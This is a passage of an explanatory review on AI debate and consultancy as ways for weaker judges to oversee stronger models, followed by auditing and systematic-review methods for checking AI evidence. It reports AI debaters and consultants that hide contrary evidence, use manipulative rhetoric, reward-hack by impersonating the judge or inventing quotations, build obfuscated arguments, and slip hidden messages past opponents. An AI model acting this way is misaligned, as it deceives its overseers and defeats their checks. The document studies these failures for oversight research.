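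Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies. GPT-4 used less than half as much quoted text per round as people did and often repeated quotations. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant was wrong, but only 74% of the time when it was right, perhaps because its clumsy attempts to mislead them were easy to spot. The AI consultant did not yet mislead people well enough for an opponent to make much difference.

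### Better debaters and verified quotations

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a clear benefit with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used similar stories and questions but a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the software kept the one that a model predicted would be most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and at most 900 words in total.

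Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. For language model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. In earlier research, people who could read the whole story scored 89% on a similar set of questions, so human judges in the debates came close to that score without reading the whole story.

Software checked the AIs' quotations against the story and labelled each one verified or unverified, but the unverified ones stayed in the argument. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations, but the AI judges sometimes believed unverified ones. In a survey, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations to decide.

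Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by having GPT-4-Turbo judge three kinds of transcript. In both debate and consultancy, it was most accurate when the AIs could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. An AI defending a wrong answer could lie about the story more easily without verified quotations, and an AI defending the right answer had a strong advantage when only quotations were allowed. Much of the harm in consultancy may therefore come from what the consultant writes around the quotations, at least for this judge and for stories that contain a clear answer.

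### Why persuasive debaters helped and persuasive consultants did not

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. They changed the number of drafts a model wrote before another model picked the most convincing one, and sometimes had the first model revise its arguments in response to criticism. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate.

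In consultancy, extra effort helped an AI defending a wrong answer more than one defending a right answer. Khan and colleagues think this is because ordinary training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones. In debate, the side with the right answer gained more, partly by finding passages that exposed the other side's mistakes.

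The main evidence for these trends comes from AI judges. Human judges were less accurate when they judged debates between two less persuasive models than debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which is consistent with the trend for debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found a weaker effect of debater skill, which was clearest when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see.

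If the pattern holds, debate has an important advantage as a training method. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing, and consultancy has the same weakness. An opponent could turn some of the pressure to be convincing towards finding better evidence, unless the debaters learn to win by rhetoric or share blind spots.

### Why judges still chose the wrong answer

Khan and colleagues read all 161 sessions that ended in a wrong judgment. Michael and colleagues had done the same for their human debates and consultancies, with roughly 25 wrong judgments in each format. A session could have several causes of error, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

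| Cause of a wrong judgment | Human consultants | Human debaters | AI consultants | AI debaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending a wrong answer | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Side with the right answer used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked an argument or evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Debater with the right answer did not properly answer the opponent | – | 21% | – | 26% |

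Khan and colleagues found that in most of the failed consultancies, the consultant quoted passages that plausibly supported its answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. Judges asked for contrary evidence but usually failed to get it, so they could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed. Investors in Dye's model face the same uncertainty when a manager says nothing. Judges were too trusting in only 14% of the failed consultancies, so more suspicion would probably not have been enough.

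In a debate, the opponent has to find the missing passage instead of the judge, and most failures happened when the opponent did a poor job of finding it. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the AI with the right answer did not quote it or repeated an earlier quotation instead. In about a quarter of the failed debates, the right answer was also hard to demonstrate with quotations.

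Michael and colleagues also found that in a quarter of their failed debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Requiring a second round would be an easy fix.

Questioning the AIs seems to matter less than having an opponent. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who only read a finished debate. Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. On finished debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgments, and 94% of those judgments were right. A checker could set aside the less confident judgments for further research.

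### Does debate help when nothing is hidden?

An opposing AI can supply a passage that the first AI left out, but a checker who has all the evidence may still not understand it. Kenton and colleagues compared these two situations using nine sets of questions. In three sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the debaters and the judge had the same information. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were models of equal or lower ability.

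Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy across all these tasks. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate was not clearly better than letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, both did worse with debate.

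On the questions with a hidden article, all but the weakest judge benefited from debate, but every judge did better still when it could read the article. If the evidence pool is small enough to read, a checker may be better off reading it than asking two AIs to argue about it.

More recent results are better for tasks where nothing is hidden. In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve problems in code, mathematics or logic, and a second model critique the solutions. The critic was free to agree with a solution. It helped in five of eight pairings of models and subjects, mostly by leading the judge to reject wrong solutions.

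In one pairing, Claude Opus 4.5, judging alone, accepted every solution that Claude Opus 4.6 argued for on a set of logic puzzles, although only 60.8% were right. Adding a critic raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 10.9 percentage points. The weakest judges did not benefit, because they tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them.

Even the stronger judges may have relied heavily on the critic's verdict. In one pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right but 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Problems that mislead the critic are probably harder in general, but Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit came from the judge following a critic that was better at the task. Following the critic can improve accuracy without improving the judge's understanding of the evidence.

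### Contested claims and unfamiliar science

Unlike the judges who had never seen the stories, people often have opinions about a claim before an AI argues about it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true before and after three rounds with GPT-4o, which had relevant sources to cite and played either both debaters or a single consultant.

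Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies. Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the advantage among sceptics could have been chance. People with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of their debates, compared with 22.9% of their consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues' figures show substantial persuasion by consultants who argued only one side, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that people often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them. When a correct consultant disagreed with someone, the person switched to the consultant's answer 75% of the time. The rate was 51% when the consultant was wrong and the person had started out right, so prior knowledge gave people some protection.

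In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with 507 people on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued in turns of up to 100 words. The researchers gave it no hidden text to quote and relied on it knowing more than the participants.

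Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates (p = 0.028). Consultancy made no significant difference, as accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The groups were small because the study also tested other set-ups. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With so few people, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and the nine-point gap between the groups after the session could also be chance. The debate group had started ten points lower, which left more room to improve. The result is better evidence that debate changed wrong beliefs than that it made people reliable judges.

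Majority votes did somewhat better. When Carro and colleagues combined the judgments of several people who had read a debate, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Discussing the debate afterwards did not help further.

The same debates helped weaker AI judges much less. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though not quite significantly. A small open model, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models already knew the right answers in at least 85% of cases, so they had less to gain than the people did, but that does not explain why some got worse. Developers would often want AI judges because human time is expensive, so poor results from AI judges would limit how widely they could use debate.

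| Experiment with human judges | Debate | Consultancy | Before or without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden story, human debaters (2023) | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| Hidden story, GPT-4 (2023) | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| Hidden story, GPT-4-Turbo (2024) | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o (2025) | 70.1% | 60.0% | 63.2% and 61.4% |
| Unfamiliar science, Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | 57.6% | 48.8% | 41.3% and 51.3% |

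Where the table gives two starting figures, the first is for the debate group and the second for the consultancy group. Debate led consultancy by nine or ten points in every experiment except the one with poor AI debaters. But people were much more accurate when the answer was in a story and software had verified the quotations. Khan and colleagues expected this kind of limit, warning that without verifiable evidence, a debater could invent an alternative account and the judge would have no way to tell.

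### How much does a half-wrong consultant tell us?

Consultants in these experiments defended a wrong answer about half the time. This makes the comparison with debate fair, because the judge starts with even odds in both set-ups. Michael and colleagues describe this form of consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which human raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues call it a weak baseline, since a useful AI would be right more than half the time.

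The results of Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Combining the groups in their detailed table, people were right about 84% of the time after hearing a correct consultant and 37% after hearing a wrong one. If the AI is right in a share s of cases, a person's expected accuracy with a consultant is:

accuracy = 0.84 × s + 0.37 × (1 − s)

When s is 50%, this gives roughly the 60% accuracy found in the experiment. When s is 70%, it matches the accuracy of debate, and when s is 90%, it gives 79%, nine points better than debate. This assumes that the claims the AI gets wrong are no harder to judge than the others.

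Even then, debate would catch more of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI makes 100 claims and ten are wrong. On the same figures, people who hear only the AI's side would reject about four of the ten wrong claims, while people who read debates would reject seven. But debate readers would also reject 27 of the 90 correct claims, compared with about 14 for people who hear only the AI's side.

Kenton and colleagues approximated this with AI judges by looking only at cases where the consultant was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. The consultant was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions without one, and 71% of questions that included images. On the hidden-article questions, judges were more accurate with this consultant than with debate. But when the AI's chosen answer was wrong, judges were much better at noticing the error if an opponent challenged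 the answer. If developers trained the AI on such judgments, consultancy would be more likely than debate to reinforce its mistakes.

Assigning wrong answers half the time may understate the risk in other ways. Researchers assign them regardless of how hard the question is, whereas an AI's real mistakes tend to be on hard questions, which a judge is also more likely to get wrong. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate when the consultant had chosen a wrong answer itself than when it had been told to defend one.

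Models trained to be helpful and honest may also be unusually poor at defending an answer they would reject. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned the wrong side. The researchers reduced the problem by choosing the most plausible wrong answer to each question. An AI that believed its mistake, or that training had made better at winning approval, would be less likely to reveal the mistake by conceding or arguing poorly.

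Judges in a consultancy experiment also have good reason to be suspicious. In Michael and colleagues' study, the same people took turns as judges and debaters, so they knew that consultants often had to defend wrong answers. A person using an AI that is right nine times out of ten has less reason to doubt any given answer and may not ask about missing evidence.

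## When does an opponent fail to correct the selection?

An opponent can correct a one-sided selection only if it has the missing evidence, can present it in the space allowed, and faces a judge who weighs it correctly. Each condition can fail, and most of the remedies researchers have proposed are partial.

### A judge who responds to style

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way an AI argues can change a verdict when the facts stay the same. The debates used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both had the whole story and were told not to invent facts.

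In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a technique that exploits a known weakness in human judgment. That side wrote at greater length, used professional-sounding jargon, committed logical fallacies, or built its case around information the judge had seen early. The correct side used these techniques as often as the incorrect side. In the other four debates, neither side used them.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit. The techniques shifted judgments towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Someone otherwise equally likely to choose either side would therefore choose the manipulating side about 59% of the time.

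None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect alone. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but few people saw each technique. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not come from style alone.

The researchers also screened the debates before showing them to people. Six AI models judged each one, and a manipulated debate stayed in the study only if at least one model moved towards the manipulating side and none moved away. So ordinary jargon or padding would probably have a smaller effect. But an AI trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked on its judge.

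Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches, to keep everything else constant, so the opponent had no chance to respond to the manipulation. A real opponent could point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. The experiment therefore shows that judges are vulnerable to manipulation, but not how much of its effect an opponent could undo.

Pointing out the manipulation might help. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified that side after giving their verdict, so some may have called it biased because they had already rejected it.

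People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. However, each story used only one order, so they were comparing two stories with two others, and the two in which the accusing side spoke second may have been harder.

The researchers suggest giving judges a checklist that asks about the evidence, the logic and the replies before they decide, but have not tested this. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but the gap could also reflect differences between the stories.

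### What debaters learn when training rewards winning

The AIs in the detective study used manipulative techniques because the researchers told them to. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) found that AIs can learn similar techniques from training alone, but that a model trained with an opponent exploited its judge less than a model trained without one.

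The researchers used competition-style mathematics problems. One Gemini model learned to play both a solver, who wrote a solution, and a critic, who attacked it. A weaker Gemini model judged whether the solver's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. In the comparison condition, the solver had no critic. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them for training in either condition.

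Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. The solver learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained it. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge largely kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

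| Source of the reward | Solver's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on correct answers. That is only two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important. Without known answers, developers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so they would not know when to stop training.

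Some of that stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for the debate runs, and only half of each batch trained the solver. But slower learning alone would not explain why the solver reached a higher peak.

These results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think that players will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

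The critic's instructions also mattered less than its reward. One version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end of training, it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, whichever prompt it had. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning step and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, the critic invented quotations from the solution and wrote in bold and capitals. Letting the solver reply helped the judge. Software that checks quotations against their source, as in the experiments with hidden stories, would catch the invented quotations but not the critic's other bluffs.

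The judge could see the whole solution, so the study did not test whether a critic would reveal evidence that the solver left out. A persuasive critic may also mislead the judge more easily when a claim has no checkable answer. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar mathematics experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious criticism.

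### What a short extract cannot show

An honest debater may have the right evidence but be unable to fit it into a few quotations. In the human debates about hidden stories, Michael and colleagues chose questions that needed more than one or two sentences of context. Judges still did well, which suggests that debaters can connect several short passages in an argument. But the answers to some questions, such as whether a story's narrator comes to admire another character, depend on the whole text. Each side can then quote genuine passages for its view, and the judge cannot tell which are typical.

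Claims that something is absent from a text are easier to check in a debate than when a single AI provides citations. If an AI wrongly claims that a report never mentions side effects, an opponent can refute it by quoting one sentence that does. If an opponent that has read the whole report quotes no such sentence, the judge has good reason to believe the claim. This works less well for a claim about everything ever published, because the opponent may have missed the relevant page.

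A debater can also palter by choosing extracts that are all accurate but misleading together. Barnes and Christiano encountered this in 2020 while testing debate with human debaters (*Debate update*). Their rules narrowed each debate to a single disputed claim, so an opponent had nothing to attack if every claim was true. They then let the opponent also dispute whether the claims in that round, taken together, favoured the answer. This rule addresses paltering directly, although the judge still has to understand how the claims fit together.

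Alternatively, the judge can evaluate the entire debate instead of one disputed point. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes this as less brittle, but warns that some questions would then take enormous resources to settle and others might be impossible to settle.

Some knowledge may have no short argument behind it. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. An experienced doctor may recognise a disease from having seen hundreds of cases, and no small selection of those cases would convey what the doctor has learned.

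In such cases, a debate should ideally leave the judge unsure. Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities, hoping to make this possible, but the judges were overconfident when they felt most certain. Judges who were at least 95% confident after a human debate were right 88% of the time.

### Long arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a more serious problem when people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing an error that the opponent could not locate. They call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

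They illustrate the idea with a very large number that has prime factors nobody can find. A quick mathematical test shows that such factors exist without revealing them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a size X and makes two claims:

1. The number has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. The number has no prime factor larger than X.

The opponent knows that at least one claim is false but not which one, because finding out would mean finding a factor. If the opponent challenges a claim, the dishonest debater splits that claim's range into two smaller ones, and the opponent has to choose again. By the time the range is small enough for the judge to check, it almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater appears to be right.

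The same trick can work without difficult mathematics. To defend a false conclusion, a debater can pick a related statement that is about 50% likely to be true and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The debater then claims both that the statement is true and that it implies the conclusion. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the opponent may not know which. Barnes and Christiano show how to keep splitting the claims so that only one remains false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, and a judge who checked 100 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

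Such dishonest arguments are hard to reject because honest arguments can also be long, and a single mistake can ruin them. In both cases, one side trusts the argument while the other insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano could not find a reliable way for the judge to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

AI research reports could have this problem without any intent to deceive. Suppose a report reaches its conclusion through 300 cited claims, and a second AI thinks the conclusion is wrong because it conflicts with other evidence. Unless the second AI can say which claim is mistaken, a judge who checks a few citations will probably find nothing wrong and side with the report.

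It is unclear how often this would happen in practice. The factoring example is artificial, and Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that an honest debater might be able to explain why its own argument is much easier to check. Their physics debates were more realistic, but Barnes and Christiano did not systematically test whether other experts could find the errors. They also thought the tactic was less clearly useful in ordinary, unstructured debates, where a dishonest debater has many other ways to confuse the judge.

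### Estimating the chance of an error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent does not have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover splits its claim into several smaller claims.
2. The estimator says how likely each of them is to be true.
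3. The prover picks one and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error and loses points when it is wrong. The number of points depends on the size of the error.

Suppose the prover makes ten claims, and both AIs know that one is false but not which one. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times out of ten, gaining 0.1 points each time, and will lose 0.9 points the other time. On average it gains nothing, so hiding the flaw has not helped.

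If all ten claims are true and the prover knows it, the prover gains 0.1 points every time, so an estimator that doubts true claims loses points. This discourages it from doubting everything.

But the loss is small, and this creates a problem for honest arguments that depend on every step. By giving each of the ten claims a 90% chance, the estimator can cast serious doubt on the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about any one claim. The method therefore works only for arguments that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, meaning that small changes in the probability of each claim cannot greatly change the probability of the conclusion:

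chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × chance that each smaller claim is wrong

The number ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug show it to be effective, when two-thirds of them do. If eight of twelve studies are favourable, at least two of the eight would have to be wrong for the claim to fail. This argument has a ρ of 4, so if each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 20% chance of failing. An argument with 20 steps that must all be true has a ρ of 20, so the same 5% chance of error per step could make the argument certain to fail if no two errors ever occurred together.

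The guarantee also rests on other assumptions:

- An honest prover can correctly answer every smaller claim it makes.
- People judge the simplest claims correctly.
- Training finds the strategies that the theory shows to exist.

The last assumption may be hard to meet. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, but the proof constructs it using the true answers. The computation allowed for the estimator also grows about eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the prover can make only a few claims at a time.

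The method rejects any unstable argument, whether it is true or false. This is safer than accepting a false argument, but it does not solve the original problem of how to recognise a long, fragile argument that is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computer-checked proofs could handle mathematical claims of this kind. The paper contains no experiments, and its guarantee concerns the debaters' average rewards, not the verdict in each debate. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier one.

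### Debaters that make the same mistake

An opponent cannot show evidence it has never seen. In the experiments with hidden stories, both debaters had the whole text. If two AIs instead share a search tool that returns only the three favourable trials of the migraine drug, the opponent can criticise those trials but cannot produce the other seven. Someone who plants pages in the search results can mislead both AIs in the same way.

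Even if both AIs have all the evidence, they may misunderstand it in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. Choosing models from different companies does not fully solve this problem. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

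These results are less discouraging for debate than for voting, because a vote needs a majority to be right, while a debate needs only one participant who knows the answer and can convince the judge. For 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. But two copies of one model are much more likely to make the same mistake than 15 different models are.

Most debate experiments don't reveal this problem because researchers assign the right answer to one debater. Outside the laboratory, both AIs may believe the same wrong answer, and an opponent told to disagree might then argue for a different wrong answer.

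An AI judge can also share the mistake. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer it already leans towards. If two sources are wrong equally often, the one whose errors resemble the model's own will therefore mislead it more. This is why a judge from the same family as the debaters may be a poor safeguard.

Still, a critic can be useful even when it is the same model as the proposer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports earlier results from experiments in which copies of one model both proposed and criticised each solution. Criticism significantly improved a weaker judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, and in those three the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. A model may catch its own error because checking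 a solution is a different task from producing one.

In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked its criticisms. Neither condition held in the other two pairings. Elasky and colleagues tested only five pairings, so they treat this as a hypothesis. They suggest testing both conditions before relying on debate. Developers can do this with problems whose answers are known. They also found that a single criticism gave almost all of the benefit, so an opponent may not need a long debate to be useful.

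Developers could reduce shared errors by letting the opponent run its own searches and by choosing an opponent model whose past mistakes differ from the first AI's. Comparing their mistakes requires questions with known answers, and the models may still share mistakes on questions where nobody knows the answer.

### True arguments chosen for another purpose

A debater can also win with a correct answer while choosing true arguments that influence the judge about something else. Suppose an AI correctly argues that a migraine drug works. Ten good trials show this, but the AI cites only the five funded by one manufacturer. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also come away with too favourable an impression of the manufacturer. The opponent gains nothing by pointing out the selection, because it would still lose the debate.

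Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a mathematical model in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and an opponent can challenge any that are inaccurate. The judge must allow small errors, since nobody can estimate a probability perfectly. The debater can therefore shift its reports slightly up or down to convey a hidden message without losing the debate. Each report conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

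Small choices can add up to a hidden message. As a simplified example, suppose a debater repeatedly has two equally good sources of different types and can cite either one first. It would normally choose at random, but instead it cites one type first 55% of the time, and the type it favours is the message. No single choice would look suspicious, but someone who knew the code would guess the message correctly 55% of the time after one choice and about 84% of the time after 100.

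Influencing a judge does not require a code, but the model measures only how much information the debate contains about the hidden subject, not whether a person would notice it or change their mind. The result is theoretical, and Holland and colleagues did not test language models or human judges. An earlier experiment gives some reason to take the concern seriously. Hu and colleagues' Generative Montage system misled AI readers by arranging true posts in a suggestive order.

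As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose that the opponent also look for small deviations that persist over many rounds, and that a debater who keeps deviating in one direction should have less influence on the result. This makes a persistent slant harder to hide but gives the judge more work. It also requires some idea of what a neutral series of reports would look like. If the debater is choosing between studies, that would mean knowing which other studies it could have cited.

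## How can a checker obtain evidence the system did not choose?

A second AI that argues the other side can only use evidence it has found, so the checker may still need evidence that neither AI selected. Financial auditors and systematic reviewers have long faced similar problems. An auditor judges a company's accounts from records the company keeps. A reviewer who already has an opinion about a treatment has to summarise the research without favouring the studies that support that opinion.

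### How auditors treat a company's own records

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the standards for auditors of US public companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, auditors who use information produced by the company should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. Opening an AI's citations tests whether its evidence is accurate, but not whether it is complete.

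To test whether the AI left out evidence, a checker has to start from a source other than the evidence the AI supplied. An auditor who takes sales from the company's list and looks for proof of each one won't find a sale that is missing from the list. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the auditor should draw from a source that includes the omitted items, such as shipping documents, and look for the matching sales on the company's list. For the migraine drug, the checker would start from a register of trials and see which ones the AI had cited.

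Under AS 1105, answers from company staff are not sufficient evidence on their own. Similarly, if a checker asked an AI whether it had left anything out, a "no" would be weak evidence.

Auditors also ask outsiders, such as customers, to confirm what they owe the company. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses which items to confirm, sends the requests and receives the replies directly. Some requests state the amount and ask whether the customer agrees, while others leave it blank for the customer to fill in. Blank forms may give more reliable evidence but get fewer replies, because they take more work. The AI equivalent of a blank form is to ask a second system the original question without showing it the first system's answer.

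A newer rule covers electronic information that a company received from outsiders and passed on to the auditor. The auditor should find out where the information came from and either test whether the company changed it or test the company's controls over it. The rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). A web page that an AI quotes is similar, since an outsider wrote it but the checker receives it from the AI. Comparing the quotation with the live page tests for changes but not omissions.

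Professionals sometimes neglect these tests. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) covers the forms on which inspectors first notify audit firms of problems. In each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, about 17% of these forms described insufficient testing of accuracy and completeness. Because this is a share of problem reports, the rate across all audits may be quite different. Some auditors had picked items to test from a company's list without doing enough to check that the list was complete.

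### How systematic reviews limit the reviewer's choices

Systematic reviewers decide how they will search and what they will include before they know which studies they will find. Cochrane's *Planning the review methods at protocol stage* says they should design the search to capture as many eligible studies as possible, published or unpublished, in any language.

McKenzie, Brennan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defining the criteria for including studies* that reviewers can change the inclusion rules later if they give a reason, but not because of what the studies found. Reviewers also choose the main outcomes in advance. In the earlier example, the migraine drug's benefit had disappeared by the third month. A checker who had decided beforehand to look at attacks after three months would notice that a quotation about the first month did not answer the question.

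Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review (C39-C42)* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study qualifies. They must document what happened to every record the search found, and give a reason for excluding any study a reader might expect to see. They also count each study only once, even if several reports describe it.

### Fixing the rules and searching independently

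Before seeing the AI's answer, a checker can write down which sources to search, which dates to cover and what would count against the claim. Software saves these rules before the AI runs its first query. Writing the rules may take only a few minutes, but writing good ones requires some knowledge of the subject. Even a rule that seemed sensible may exclude useful evidence.

An AI that writes its own rules for selecting studies may have been trained on many of them, so it could write rules that favour a particular conclusion before it searches. Human experts can do this too. Having the checker or a second AI write the rules would reduce the risk, although a second AI may have been trained on the same studies.

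The checker can search without the system's help. Under the auditing standard AS 1105, evidence that an auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. It is probably best to search before reading the AI's answer, and to use the original question instead of the AI's wording. When freelancers researched questions for about 20 minutes after seeing GPT-4's answer, they were slightly less accurate than if they had always agreed with it.

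At 20 minutes per claim, checking a report with 50 claims would take almost 17 hours. Auditors face the same limit, so they examine individually only the items that are too risky to leave to sampling. A checker could similarly research only the two or three claims on which the conclusion depends. But a person may not know the technical terms needed to find the right study, or may use a search engine that ranks the same pages the system found first.

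### A second retriever with a different index

A search tool can return only the documents in its index. A second tool with a different index can find some of the documents the first one lacks. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* measures this for medical databases, using 1,746 references that reviewers had included.

| Database searched | References found | Share of the 1,746 | Search results to screen |
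|---|---|---|---|
| Embase | 1,500 | 85.9% | 85,521 |
| MEDLINE | 1,375 | 78.8% | 56,340 |
| Both | 1,621 | 92.8% | 100,444 |

MEDLINE found 121 of the 246 references that Embase missed, or about half. If the two databases' gaps had been independent, it would have found 79% of them. Adding MEDLINE also meant screening almost 15,000 more results, about 123 for each additional reference.

A checker can use the overlap between two searches to estimate what both missed. Ecologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations:

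estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) ÷ found by both

Embase and MEDLINE had 1,254 references in common, so the formula estimates a total of 1,500 × 1,375 ÷ 1,254, or about 1,645 references. By that estimate the two searches together missed about 24 references, but they missed at least 125. The formula assumes that the searches are independent, but a reference that is hard to find in one database is often hard to find in another. A checker should therefore be only mildly reassured when two AI search tools return the same evidence, and should suspect that much is still missing when they return very different evidence.

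Searching the same collection repeatedly seems to help less. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared a single search with methods that let an AI decide what to search for next. These methods used at least twice as many model calls but did not consistently improve accuracy.

When Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia, a combination of keyword search and search by meaning found the complete evidence for 25 claims where keyword search alone did not. A second retriever that searches differently may therefore be useful even with the same collection. But another index or search method doesn't help if a trial's results were never published, or if someone has planted pages in both indexes.

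### A full search log

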